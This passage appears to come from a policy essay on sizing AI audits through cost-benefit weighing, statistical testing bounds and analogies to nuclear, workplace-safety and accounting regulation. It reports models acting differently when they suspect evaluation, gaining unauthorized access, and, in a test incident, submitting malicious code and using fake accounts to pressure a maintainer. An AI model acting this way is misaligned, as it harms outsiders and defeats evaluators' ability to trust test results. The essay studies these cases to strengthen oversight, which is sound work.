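The break-even point is a chance of 1 in 8,000. Two experts who put the chance at 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 5,000 would consider their estimates close, but they would reach opposite verdicts on the audit. The other two probabilities matter less here, because even a perfect audit followed by a perfect fix would multiply the benefit by only 2.5, while estimates of *p* can easily differ by a factor of a hundred.

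Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge and a founder of the economic analysis of law, proposed a method he called inverse cost-benefit analysis in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*. Parson (2007) explains it in *The Big One*, a review of the book. Posner divided the annual spending on avoiding a risk by the loss if it happened, which gives the probability that the spending implies. If the best estimate of the real probability is much higher, society should spend more. The method is a variant of the Hand rule in negligence law, under which a person should take a precaution that costs less than the expected harm.

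For the $5 million audit, this gives 1 in 20,000. That differs from the true break-even point because the shortcut assumes the spending removes the whole risk. Parson makes the same criticism more generally, arguing that if no available measure can reduce a risk, the right amount to spend on avoiding it is zero, however terrible it is.

### How much testing a small probability takes

An auditor could try to measure the probability by testing. If a model fails at a rate *q* in independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *q*)^*n*. Setting this to 5 percent gives *q* ≈ 3/*n*, which is the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate after *n* clean trials. At that confidence level, ruling out a rate above 1 percent takes 299 clean trials, and ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. Running 30,000 trials is cheap if each is a short question, but if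 each is a long task that uses $100 of computing, the trials alone would cost $3 million.

The chance of a catastrophe also depends on how many requests a model receives, as well as its failure rate per request. Deployed language models process billions of queries a day (Jones, Tong et al., 2025, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*). A model that failed once in 10,000 queries would fail 100,000 times in a billion. Most failures are harmless, but suppose a model will receive a billion requests where any single failure could be catastrophic. To keep the total risk below 1 in 10,000, the failure rate per request would have to be below 1 in 10 trillion. Confirming this by simple testing would take about 30 trillion trials without a failure.

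A test with no failures gives an upper bound on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. A model that can never fail and a model that fails once in 50,000 trials will both usually pass 30,000 trials. After a clean test, the auditor can correctly argue that the risk may be as high as the bound, and the developer that it may be zero.

The formula also requires independent trials that resemble the conditions of use. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a search of about 481 million transcripts for cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outsiders' systems. The search found four serious incidents, or about one per 120 million transcripts. But all four occurred in cybersecurity tests built by the same partner, where a configuration error gave the models internet access they had been told they did not have. The average over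 all the transcripts is therefore almost useless for estimating the risk in that setting.

Anthropic's earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had found only three of the four incidents. It had missed a set of transcripts of runs with internet access, which Anthropic noticed while assembling material to share with METR. Preparing for an outside investigation therefore helped uncover an incident that the internal one had missed, and nobody could have estimated the dollar value of that benefit beforehand.

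### Models that recognize tests

The 3/*n* bound is weaker still if a model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models before release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. The technical report behind that article, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

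A model can suspect a test without acting on the suspicion. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses a more direct measure from Anthropic. In 43 percent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, evidence from inside the model linked its awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. But according to the post, Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behavior, or even in which direction.

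One can at least calculate a worst case, in which a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, so only the remaining trials show how it behaves in use. If it suspects a test in 43 percent of trials, only 17,100 of 30,000 clean trials count, and the upper bound rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,700. At 96 percent, only 1,200 trials count and the bound is 1 in 400. If it always suspects a test, no number of clean trials would establish a bound.

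Misbehavior in a test can also be hard to interpret. In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with a simulated target but a real internet connection. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, described by AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. AISI says that no real-world harm resulted. The behavior was common in this setup, and a bound calculated from other setups would not have covered it.

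*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the exercise in simulation. The model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated too, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The paper reports similar results for other companies' models.

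Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat a model's attack on a target it believes to be simulated as important evidence, though a developer could argue that it is no evidence of how the model would treat a real target. Their advice seems right, since in the original incident the model held that belief about real people. It also means that an auditor should give a failed test more weight than a passed one.

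Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is because of better training or because the models knew they were being tested. Cotra raises the same doubt about alignment benchmarks, since a company's training may have taught its models to game them. If specialists who have studied the transcripts can't agree on what a clean result means, a judge or arbitrator will have trouble estimating the probability of harm from it.

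### Forecasting failures from smaller samples

Auditors can learn more from a limited number of tests if they measure how close the model came to failing. An ordinary test records each answer as safe or unsafe, but a query that the model refused once may still produce a harmful answer one time in a thousand. Jones and colleagues instead estimate a query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model gives a harmful answer when someone repeats the query.

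The method uses only the ten most dangerous queries in the test. It converts each elicitation probability *P* into a score, −log(−log *P*), and fits a straight line to the scores against the logarithm of how rare such queries are. Extending the line gives a forecast of the worst query's elicitation probability among a larger number of queries. Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of about 0.01 percent and the worst in 1,000 has about 1 percent. Their scores are roughly −2.2 and −1.5, so the line reaches −0.8 at 10,000 queries and −0.1 at 100,000. These scores correspond to probabilities of about 11 and 33 percent, although no query in the original test had much chance of success.

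The researchers tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had one AI model write 100,000 queries per substance, made forecasts from small samples and compared them with the results for larger ones. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than ones that are too high, because they give a developer false confidence. Across all the sample sizes tested, the forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method.

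Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments assume users will send the same kinds of queries as the testers did, and so don't account for attackers who adapt to the model's defenses. They also extrapolate by at most three orders of magnitude, though they expect the method to work at larger scales. Most of the experiments used the probabilities a model assigns to particular words, because estimating the same thing by repeated sampling takes far more computation. An auditor using the method would therefore have a specific reason to ask for word probabilities as well as answers.

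Later methods can estimate smaller probabilities with fewer samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling, which draws samples from a process that produces the rare event more often and then corrects for the difference. The method alters a model's activations to create an unsafe version, then calculates how likely the original would have been to give the same harmful answers. With 500 samples, it can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 for a given query. At that probability, 500 ordinary samples would contain no harmful answer about 95 percent of the time. However, the method requires white-box access because it changes activations.

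*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated how often 12 models would consume extreme amounts of computing resources. The estimates varied substantially with the model and the distribution of prompts. Two competent auditors could therefore report quite different probabilities for the same model if they made different assumptions about what users will type.

These methods let an auditor learn meaningfully more from a fixed budget. But a forecast accurate to within a factor of ten still would not settle whether the $5 million audit in the example is worth its cost, because the benefit could be $4 million or $40 million.

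### Why the errors tend to favor refusal

At least four distortions make errors in the weighing more likely to block useful audits than to lead to unnecessary ones. Random errors would do both about equally often.

A developer can document the burden of an audit with engineers' timesheets, computing bills and a launch date, while an auditor who fears a catastrophe can offer only a range of probabilities as evidence of the benefit. Burbank's warning that judges favor what they can measure is especially relevant here. Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, adds that people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of truly catastrophic losses, and that politicians may delay precautions whose costs are immediate and whose benefits are distant. Leaving out a probability because nobody can quantify it amounts to treating it as zero. Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic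 Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, warns that ignoring such risks can seriously skew an analysis, and gives runaway AI as an example of a risk without precedent.

Worthwhile audits can look like waste because they may find nothing for decades. In the case where the chance of harm is 1 in 1,000, assuming for simplicity that this is the chance that a dangerous flaw is present, the audit is worth eight times its cost. But it detects only half of such flaws, so an average of one in 2,000 audits would find one. A developer that paid for one audit a year, each on a new model, would spend $100 million over 20 years and have about a 1 percent chance of finding even one flaw.

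Null results on an unchanged model reduce the value of auditing it again. If each new audit has an independent 50 percent chance of finding the flaw, a clean result roughly halves the remaining risk. The second audit is then worth $20 million, the third $10 million and the fourth $5 million, which just covers its cost. A developer would be right to object to a fifth. Researchers have measured diminishing returns for known failures too. But the calculation starts over with a new model, because null results on the old one don't show that the new one is free of the flaw.

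Much of the harm would fall on people who take no part in the dispute. The software maintainer whom Mythos 5 tried to deceive had no say in how AISI set up its test or which safeguards Anthropic switched off for it. Cotra observes that outsiders would suffer from a catastrophic loss of control over AI but stand to gain much less than company employees from faster development. A developer and an auditor can therefore negotiate in good faith and still agree on too small an audit, because each mainly weighs its own gains and losses.

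Liability does not fully correct this, because a company can't pay more than it has. If a developer with $10 billion in assets causes $100 billion in harm, it goes bankrupt and the victims bear the rest. If the chance of that harm is 1 in 1,000, the audit would save the developer an expected $4 million in damages. A developer that considered only its own losses would therefore refuse to pay $5 million for the audit, even though it is worth $40 million to society. The amount in controversy under Rule 26 would be a similarly poor guide, since a plaintiff can demand $100 billion from a company that can't pay it.

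### When the expected loss has no obvious limit

The example also assumed that the size of the harm is known. If it isn't, the expected loss can depend almost entirely on the worst outcomes one considers. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance of a $1 billion harm, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $10 billion harm, a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $100 billion harm, and so on. Each size of harm adds $10 million to the expected loss, so the total keeps growing as one includes larger harms. If the chance instead fell a hundredfold at each step, the additions would shrink from $10 million to $1 million to $100,000, and the total would never reach $12 million.

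The economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that rational decision-makers facing an unfamiliar catastrophe will often have to work with a fat-tailed distribution, in which probabilities fall only slowly as outcomes become more extreme. He reasoned that someone who knows the spread of a bell-shaped distribution can calculate that extreme events are vanishingly rare. But someone who has to estimate the spread from a finite sample must allow for it being larger than it looks, and this fattens the tails. More observations help a great deal in the middle of the distribution but much less at the extremes, where there are hardly any observations.

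Weitzman's dismal theorem derives an infinite expected loss by combining a fat tail with a measure of losses in welfare, which assumes that a dollar matters far more to people who have lost nearly everything. A fat tail does not produce this result by itself. In his model, the probability of a disaster falls as a power of its scale, while the welfare loss grows exponentially. The loss eventually grows faster than the probability falls, however many observations one has, so the expected loss has no limit.

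An obvious objection is that no real loss is infinite, since people cannot lose more than everything. Weitzman accepts this and adds a limit based on the value of a statistical life, which economists derive from what people pay for small reductions in their risk of death. That value is very roughly 100 times a person's annual consumption. He thinks the corresponding figure for the survival of civilization, per person, should presumably be much higher. The limit makes the answer finite, but the answer still depends on a figure that nobody knows how to set. If the figure is 1,000 times annual consumption, his formula implies that society should give up about 83 percent of its consumption to remove a 0.5 percent chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. The share is 33 percent if the figure is 100 and 98 percent if it is 10,000.

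In a draft paper, the economist William Nordhaus (2010) argued that the theorem holds only under limited conditions on the structure of uncertainty and people's aversion to risk. Weitzman (2011) replied in part that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to their technical form. This seems a reasonable concession, because a decision-maker who has to approve or refuse an audit is not much better off if the expected loss is enormous and very sensitive to assumptions rather than infinite.

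Weitzman also says that ordinary cost-benefit analysis works when strong prior knowledge limits the total damage, because unlikely extreme outcomes then matter much less. This exception covers most AI audits. A hiring tool, for example, could treat every applicant unfairly but could not end civilization. Weitzman did list "runaway computer systems" among a few possible worldwide catastrophes, alongside pandemics and asteroids. In 2009 he thought none of them was nearly as critical as climate change, though he conceded that this might be little more than intuition.

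### The case for weighing anyway

If an unlimited loss always outweighed the burden of an audit, an auditor could justify any demand, including one for a model's weights, every user's conversations and a year's delay, by describing how the model might end the world. A $5 million audit and a $5 billion audit would both pass, with no way to choose between them, because each would have an unlimited expected benefit. Judges developed limits on discovery partly to stop parties from searching an opponent's files on a hunch, and that reason still applies when the hunch is about extinction.

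Auditors are also scarce, and time they spend on one remote risk can't be spent on other risks. Suppose the team in the example could instead spend its $5 million on a flaw with a 1 in 10 chance of causing $200 million in harm. With a 60 percent chance of detection and a 90 percent chance of a successful fix, that audit would be worth $10.8 million. This is clearly a better use of the team's time than the audit worth $4 million, but a rule that always put catastrophes first would require the team to choose the less valuable audit.

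Sunstein makes the same point about whole societies in *‘We simply do not know’*, an essay on regulation when probabilities are unknown. A society that spends heavily to remove even one potentially catastrophic hazard might have nothing left for extremely bad ones that are 90 percent likely. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, find that a society facing several possible catastrophes should not necessarily avert them all, even if the benefit of averting each one exceeds the cost. One reason may be that people who give up 83 percent of their consumption to avert one catastrophe, as in Weitzman's figures, cannot give up the same amount again to avert another.

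Precaution can also count both for and against the same step. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) argues that a strong rule against creating risks is paralyzing, because every available step creates some. In an AI audit, for example, the auditor may need the model's weights to find a catastrophic flaw, but sharing them creates another place they could be stolen from, and a thief could strip out the model's safeguards. A rule based only on avoiding the worst case would forbid both sharing the weights and withholding them. Someone who weighed the two risks might have the auditor work on the developer's premises.

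When the potential harm is very large, weighing also has the advantage of forcing the auditor to explain how the audit would help. If an audit has no chance of detecting the flaw, its expected benefit is zero however large the harm. Auditors can reasonably be expected to give this explanation, because they usually know much more about how well their methods work than about the probability of a catastrophe.

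### What Posner and Sunstein concede

Posner used cost-benefit analysis to argue that governments should do more about catastrophic risks. According to Parson, Posner put annual spending on the risk of asteroid impacts at about $4 million. A two-kilometer asteroid might kill 1.5 billion people, a loss he valued at $3 quadrillion. That spending would be appropriate if the chance of such an impact were about 1 in 800 million a year, but the estimated chance was about 1 in 250,000. Even if that estimate were a hundred times too high, the calculation would still support spending more.

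The weighing is less reliable in Posner's other example, a new particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York that some people feared might set off a chain reaction and destroy the Earth. Posner first estimated the collider's net benefit at $400 million, then assumed a 1 in 10 million annual chance of disaster, which turned the benefit into a net loss of $100 million. Parson shows that substituting an upper bound from the European laboratory CERN, 1 in 500 million a year, reduces the cost of the risk from $500 million to $10 million and so restores a net benefit. Most physicists thought even these bounds were far too high. The $5 million audit is closer to this case than to the asteroid, because reasonable estimates fall on both sides of the break-even point.

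Resources for the Future's notice *Environmental Catastrophe and Cost-Benefit Analysis* describes a lecture by Posner on how analysts must modify cost-benefit analysis to make it usable for catastrophes. In *Public policy towards catastrophe*, Posner (2008) also writes that policymakers pay too little attention to disasters of very low or unknown probability.

His book also shows how quickly a judgment about probability can become outdated. In 2004 he set aside the risk of superintelligent machines attacking or enslaving people because he thought the threat was decades of scientific advances away. Cotra reports that by September 2026 a number of AI researchers and industry leaders believed the risk of humanity losing control of AI was urgent enough to justify slowing development soon. They may be wrong, but a decision to ignore a risk because it is remote should at least lapse after a set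 period.

Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, mainly argues against maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He calls it generally "a terrible idea" for regulatory policy because it is likely to reduce well-being, but he accepts that it can be attractive under some conditions, including fat tails and cases where nobody can assign probabilities. For many other cases he recommends break-even analysis, which needs only a range of probabilities. If experts agreed that the chance of the $100 billion harm was between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 500, the audit would be worth between $8 million and $80 million and should go ahead. A range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 would not settle whether it should.

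In *'We simply do not know'*, Sunstein suggests asking how much worse one option's worst case is than the other's, and how much we would give up by avoiding it. People can often answer both questions without knowing the probabilities. He concedes that strong protective measures are reasonable if the chance of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and he names artificial intelligence as a possible case. His objections to maximin are most persuasive against precautions that sacrifice a great deal, such as giving up the benefits of AI altogether. An audit usually sacrifices much less. A $5 million audit would cost a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue 0.01 percent of that revenue, although it could ruin a startup, and a long delay could be expensive for either.

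Weitzman, in turn, concedes that the dismal theorem should not lead people to abandon cost-benefit analysis, but he also warns against treating catastrophe as just another number to plug in. He admits that he does not know how much extra caution the theorem justifies. But he would put the burden of proof on anyone who leaves the worst outcomes out of the calculation.

These positions still allow a more limited use of weighing. The auditor would first have to show that the threat is credible, a condition Sunstein takes from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, who defends maximin only for realistic threats. The auditor might describe how a specific ability could lead to the harm and offer some evidence that the model has that ability or may soon acquire it. Credibility is also a matter of judgment, and Sunstein notes that two standard examples in this literature, nuclear power and genetically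 modified crops, now look badly out of date. But it is easier to judge whether a threat is credible than whether its probability is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000.

A credible threat would then justify a minimum amount of auditing regardless of the estimated probability of disaster, much as some other fields set legal floors or give safety extra weight. The auditor and developer could still weigh different methods within that minimum. The developer could not refuse the $5 million audit by arguing that the chance of disaster is only 1 in 10,000, but it could propose a $2 million audit that is just as likely to find the flaw.

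## How nuclear, workplace-safety and accounting rules limit the weighing

Regulators of nuclear power also deal with accidents that are rare and potentially catastrophic. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, must ignore cost when ordering some safety measures and consider it before ordering others. British workplace law allows cost as a factor but gives extra weight to safety. US accounting rules fix how sure an auditor has to be and let the amount of work vary. An AI audit could draw on all three approaches.

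### Adequate protection under the nuclear backfit rule

A backfit is a change that the NRC orders to the design, equipment or procedures of a plant it has already licensed. The NRC's first backfit rule, from 1970, did not mention cost. The presidential commission on the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island complained that the rule had not made the NRC consider systematically whether older plants needed improvement. The head of an NRC task force wrote in 1985 that backfits had cost consumers billions of dollars and may sometimes have made plants less safe. GAO, the investigative agency of Congress, wanted the NRC to define backfits more precisely and to impose them only after a documented analysis. In 1985 the NRC adopted a new rule that required such an analysis and added a cost test.

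The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, challenged the rule in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, arguing that the Atomic Energy Act never allows the NRC to consider cost in a backfit decision. In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987), the court rejected that argument but struck down the rule anyway. It held that the act has two tiers. The NRC must ensure "adequate protection" of public health and safety, and it may not consider cost when it sets or enforces that level. The NRC may also require more than adequate protection, and because this power is optional, it can base the decision on a strict cost-benefit analysis.

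The NRC had already accepted that every plant must meet the existing minimum whatever the cost, but it lost because it also wanted to weigh costs whenever it considered raising that minimum. The judges cited a 1973 decision in which the NRC's predecessor reasoned that a nuclear plant is "no safer because it is needed". Similarly, an AI model's commercial value may be a reason to accept a danger, but it is not evidence that the danger is small.

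The NRC rewrote the rule in 1988, and the two tiers remain in eCFR's *§ 50.109 Backfitting*, the government's online text as of July 17, 2026. The NRC must always order a backfit that is necessary for adequate protection. The cost test also does not apply to a change that brings a plant into compliance with its license, the NRC's rules or the owner's own written commitments. Any other backfit must substantially increase protection, and the increase must justify the direct and indirect costs. A change with a tiny benefit therefore fails even if it is very cheap, which spares owners a long series of minor demands.

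Cost has a limited role in deciding how a nuclear plant achieves adequate protection. If several methods would work, the owner can ordinarily choose among them. If the NRC has to prescribe one, it may consider cost as long as the method provides adequate protection. Under a similar rule, an AI developer could not refuse a necessary audit because it was too expensive, but could propose a cheaper one that works equally well. The exception for written commitments would also suit the safety frameworks that AI developers publish.

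An audit demands information rather than new equipment, so a companion provision, section 50.54(f), may be the closer model. According to the NRC's backfitting guidelines, it covers requests for information from plant owners. Before sending a request, the NRC must make sure that the issue's potential safety significance justifies the burden, unless it is only verifying compliance with requirements that already apply to the plant. It doesn't have to estimate how likely the files are to reveal a problem. An AI auditor also has difficulty predicting what an audit will find, but could more easily explain why the subject matters.

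### How stable the nuclear minimum is

The NRC is rewriting much of its rulebook under an executive order that President Trump signed in May 2025. Its July 1, 2026 proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would set new thresholds for design changes that the agency orders during construction. For certified designs, greater standardization would no longer be a reason to order a change, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (Hale, 2026) describes a second proposal, issued in September, that would update how the NRC establishes new or revised requirements for existing facilities, which is the subject of the backfit rule.

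The ban on considering cost comes from the court's reading of the Atomic Energy Act, so the NRC cannot remove it by changing its own rules. But it can change its view of what adequate protection requires, as long as it does not rely on cost to do so. In a September 18 letter, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) asked the agency to explain each requirement it had materially changed or removed and to show that the new framework would still provide adequate protection. So a minimum that is exempt from weighing can still become weaker, and outsiders may struggle to tell whether the reason was better evidence or a wish to save money.

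### Gross disproportion in British safety law

The leading British case is *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949). A miner died when the side of an underground road collapsed at a point that had no supports, and his widow sued. The law required the Coal Board, as the mine's owner, to secure such roads unless it could show that doing so was not reasonably practicable. The Board argued that supporting every road in every mine would be too expensive. The Court of Appeal found for the widow because the cost of supporting all roads did not justify leaving this one unsupported.

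Lord Justice Asquith said the owner must compare the risk with the money, time and trouble needed to prevent it. The owner can omit the precaution only if there is a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice. The owner must make this comparison before any accident happens. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable" and requires an accused employer to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable.

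The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace regulator, has no formula for how large a disproportion counts as gross. Its guidance on cost-benefit analysis mentions factors from the 1980s public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. For risks to workers, the factor was up to 3, meaning that costs could be up to three times the benefits. For risks to the public, it was 2 for low risks and 10 for high ones. The HSE also gives the example of a chemical plant with a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340. Eliminating that risk has an expected benefit of about £9,300 over 25 years. At a factor of 10, the owner might have to spend up to about £93,000, and would have to justify using a smaller factor.

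The same factor would change the result for the $5 million audit discussed earlier, which had an expected benefit of $4 million if the chance of a $100 billion harm was 1 in 10,000:

| Chance of the harm | Expected benefit | Highest justified cost with a factor of 10 | Result for the $5 million audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $40 million | $400 million | Passes |
| 1 in 10,000 | $4 million | $40 million | Passes |
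| 1 in 100,000 | $400,000 | $4 million | Fails |

The factor lowers the break-even probability from 1 in 8,000 to 1 in 80,000. That helps offset the distortions that make people undervalue audits, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty about the probability. Two experts who estimated it at 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 100,000 would still reach opposite verdicts. A larger factor would only move the disagreement to smaller probabilities, which are even harder to estimate.

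The burden of proof may help more than the factor. If credible estimates of the probability range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, comparing cost and benefit can't settle whether the $5 million audit should go ahead. The British approach requires the developer to show that the cost is grossly disproportionate, which it cannot do if most of the credible range supports the audit. Uncertainty about the probability therefore counts against the party that wants to skip the precaution.

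If the developer had to rule out the highest estimate in the range, it could not refuse an audit costing $400 million, and an auditor could support almost any demand by finding one expert with an alarming estimate. The auditor should therefore still have to show first that the threat is credible.

British practice also relies less on calculation than the factors suggest. The HSE expects employers to follow established good practice and does not let them use a cost-benefit analysis to justify doing less. For a familiar machine, good practice might be a standard type of guard that nobody has to justify again at each factory. AI auditing has far less established practice, so it would depend more on the calculation, which is the weakest part of the approach.

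An open-ended duty to act reasonably can also lack a clear stopping point. US radiation rules have long required doses to be "as low as is reasonably achievable", and the NRC proposed in July to replace this principle with explicit numerical limits. According to Power Magazine, officials said the principle had led to excessive caution and subjective expectations at very low doses. The Senate Appropriations Committee wrote that it was particularly concerned about the change. An AI developer could make a complaint like the NRC's about an auditor who always wants one more test. But numerical limits on radiation are based on decades of measurements, and nobody has comparable data on how often a model may fail to follow its instructions before the risk becomes serious.

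### The narrowing of financial-control audits

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, required large public companies to have auditors examine their internal controls over financial reporting. These controls are procedures that prevent or catch errors in a company's accounts, such as requiring one employee to approve a payment that another has entered. In 2004, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets standards for auditors of public companies, issued the first detailed standard for these audits, Auditing Standard No. 2.

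The work cost far more than many companies expected. In 2003 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) estimated that a company would spend about $91,000 a year on its own assessment of its controls. Financial Executives International, a professional association, later surveyed 217 companies and found average total costs of $4.36 million in the first year. The figures are not directly comparable, because the survey included audit fees and covered mostly large companies. Still, the gap suggests that the burden of a new kind of audit can be hard to predict, even though people usually consider the burden easier to estimate than the benefit.

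Auditing Standard No. 5 replaced the first standard in 2007. The first standard required auditors to evaluate both a company's controls and the company's own process for assessing them. The new standard dropped the second requirement and required auditors to work from the top down. They start with the financial statements and company-wide controls, identify the accounts where a serious error is reasonably possible, and then test the controls that address those risks. They need more evidence when the risk is higher. The new standard also lets them rely more on work by others, such as the company's internal auditors.

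The new standard gave auditors more freedom over how to reach a conclusion, but it did not lower the level of confidence they needed. They still had to obtain reasonable assurance, which is high but not absolute, about whether the company had any material weaknesses, meaning flaws that could let a significant error into the accounts. They also had to examine how every company prepares its end-of-period statements, even if the risk looked low.

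A 2009 SEC study, based on a survey of companies, found that the average total cost of compliance for those subject to the audit requirement fell 19 percent, from $2.87 million before the 2007 reforms to $2.33 million after them. Costs had already been falling as companies and auditors learned how to do the work, so the new standard probably accounts for only part of the decline.

In 2010, PCAOB inspectors examined 309 audits of internal controls by eight large firms and found that in 46 of them, or 15 percent, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion on the controls. The share rose to 22 percent in the following year's inspections. The PCAOB suggested that some firms might have applied the top-down approach improperly, and also mentioned staff cuts and insufficient training.

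These numbers do not prove that narrowing the scope made audits worse. Inspectors often choose audits that seem risky, so the failure rate among all audits was probably lower, and there is no comparable rate from before 2007. The financial crisis could explain some of the pressure on staff. The inspections show that an auditor can gather too little evidence under a risk-based standard without investors noticing, because an unsupported clean opinion looks like a sound one. Under a similar standard for AI audits, somebody would need to inspect the auditors' work, including the areas they decided not to test.

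### AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues borrow this part of the accounting system. They recommend a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modeled on the PCAOB. The government would approve the nonprofit's standards, and the nonprofit could revoke an auditor's accreditation. For their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), they also start from the confidence an audit has to provide and work out the necessary access from that.

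The first level, AAL-1, corresponds to the best current practice. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for all frontier AI, which they define as systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. AAL-2 is their near-term goal for the most advanced companies. It requires more non-public information and covers risks across the whole company, whereas a lower-level audit may mainly cover one system. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organizationally feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them in any important way.

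An auditor who starts from a required confidence level can decide how much to test without estimating the chance of a catastrophe. To show that a model fails in fewer than 1 percent of trials, the auditor needs the 299 clean trials mentioned earlier for 95 percent confidence, or 459 for 99 percent. Both figures stay the same whether an expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 1 million.

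The assurance levels do not set the standard that the model has to meet. In this example, someone still has to decide whether 1 percent is an acceptable failure rate and whether the trials resemble real use. An auditor can also be very confident about an unimportant claim, so even an audit at a high assurance level needs a list of the risks it must cover.

Someone also has to choose the level, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that this choice is complex. Since access is supposed to be proportional to the level, a developer that wanted to reveal less could argue for a lower one, which would revive the dispute over burden and benefit. Setting levels in advance for whole groups of companies would at least prevent developers from reopening the question during each audit, when a release date may be approaching.

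### A fixed minimum with proportionality above it

The three systems suggest a combined design for AI audits. Every developer whose models could plausibly cause a catastrophe would have to undergo a minimum audit, regardless of the estimated probability. Proportionality would apply only to requests beyond that minimum.

The minimum could begin with a published list of credible threats, such as help with biological weapons or a model that evades its developer's control. For each threat, the auditor would test a version of the model without its safeguards, check that the developer is releasing the model it submitted for testing, and read the relevant incident reports. As under the backfit rule, the developer could still propose a cheaper way to get equally good evidence.

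An auditor who wanted more, such as the full training data or an extra month of testing, would have to show that it would substantially improve the audit and that the improvement justified the burden. The tools judges use in discovery, including sampling, phasing and protective orders, would be most useful for these requests. Where there was doubt about a severe threat, the request could also be approved unless the burden was grossly disproportionate, as under the British rule.

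Under this design, the $5 million audit would have gone ahead if it was part of the minimum, even if the chance of harm was only 1 in 100,000. A $5 billion audit of the same threat would not go ahead automatically. The main difficulty is deciding whether the minimum should look more like the $5 million audit or the $5 billion one.

The D.C. Circuit recognized this problem in 1987, writing that adequate protection is "not a self-defining concept." The Union of Concerned Scientists then argued that the NRC's revised rule needed objective criteria to separate necessary precautions from merely desirable ones. Without them, the group argued, the agency could consider cost again by classifying an expensive precaution as more than adequate. In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n* (1989), the D.C. Circuit upheld the rule on its face but left the group free to challenge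 how the NRC applied it in particular cases.

The group's worry was reasonable, and it applies more strongly to AI. The NRC could use engineering standards and operating experience to decide what a reactor needs. A new AI regulator would have much less to go on, and its officials would know what each possible minimum would cost. Even if a statute told them to ignore those costs, the costs would probably have some influence on the minimum, because officials would be unlikely to require an audit that no developer could afford.

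A partial answer is to base the minimum on how likely the audit is to detect a problem. Researchers could plant known flaws in test models and measure how often auditors find them with different amounts of access, as in an earlier experiment where teams searched for an objective hidden in a model. A regulator might then require enough access to find at least 80 percent of the planted flaws. Real flaws may be harder to find than planted ones, and the regulator would still have to choose the percentage. But the dispute would at least be about detection rates, which people can measure, as they rarely can with the probability of extinction.

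It also matters who sets the minimum and when. If a developer and an auditor settle the scope privately, they may do so weeks before a release, and the people at risk have no part in the decision. A regulator could set the minimum publicly, with written reasons, before any particular product depended on it. The regulator might still set it badly, but outsiders could see the mistake and argue for changing it.

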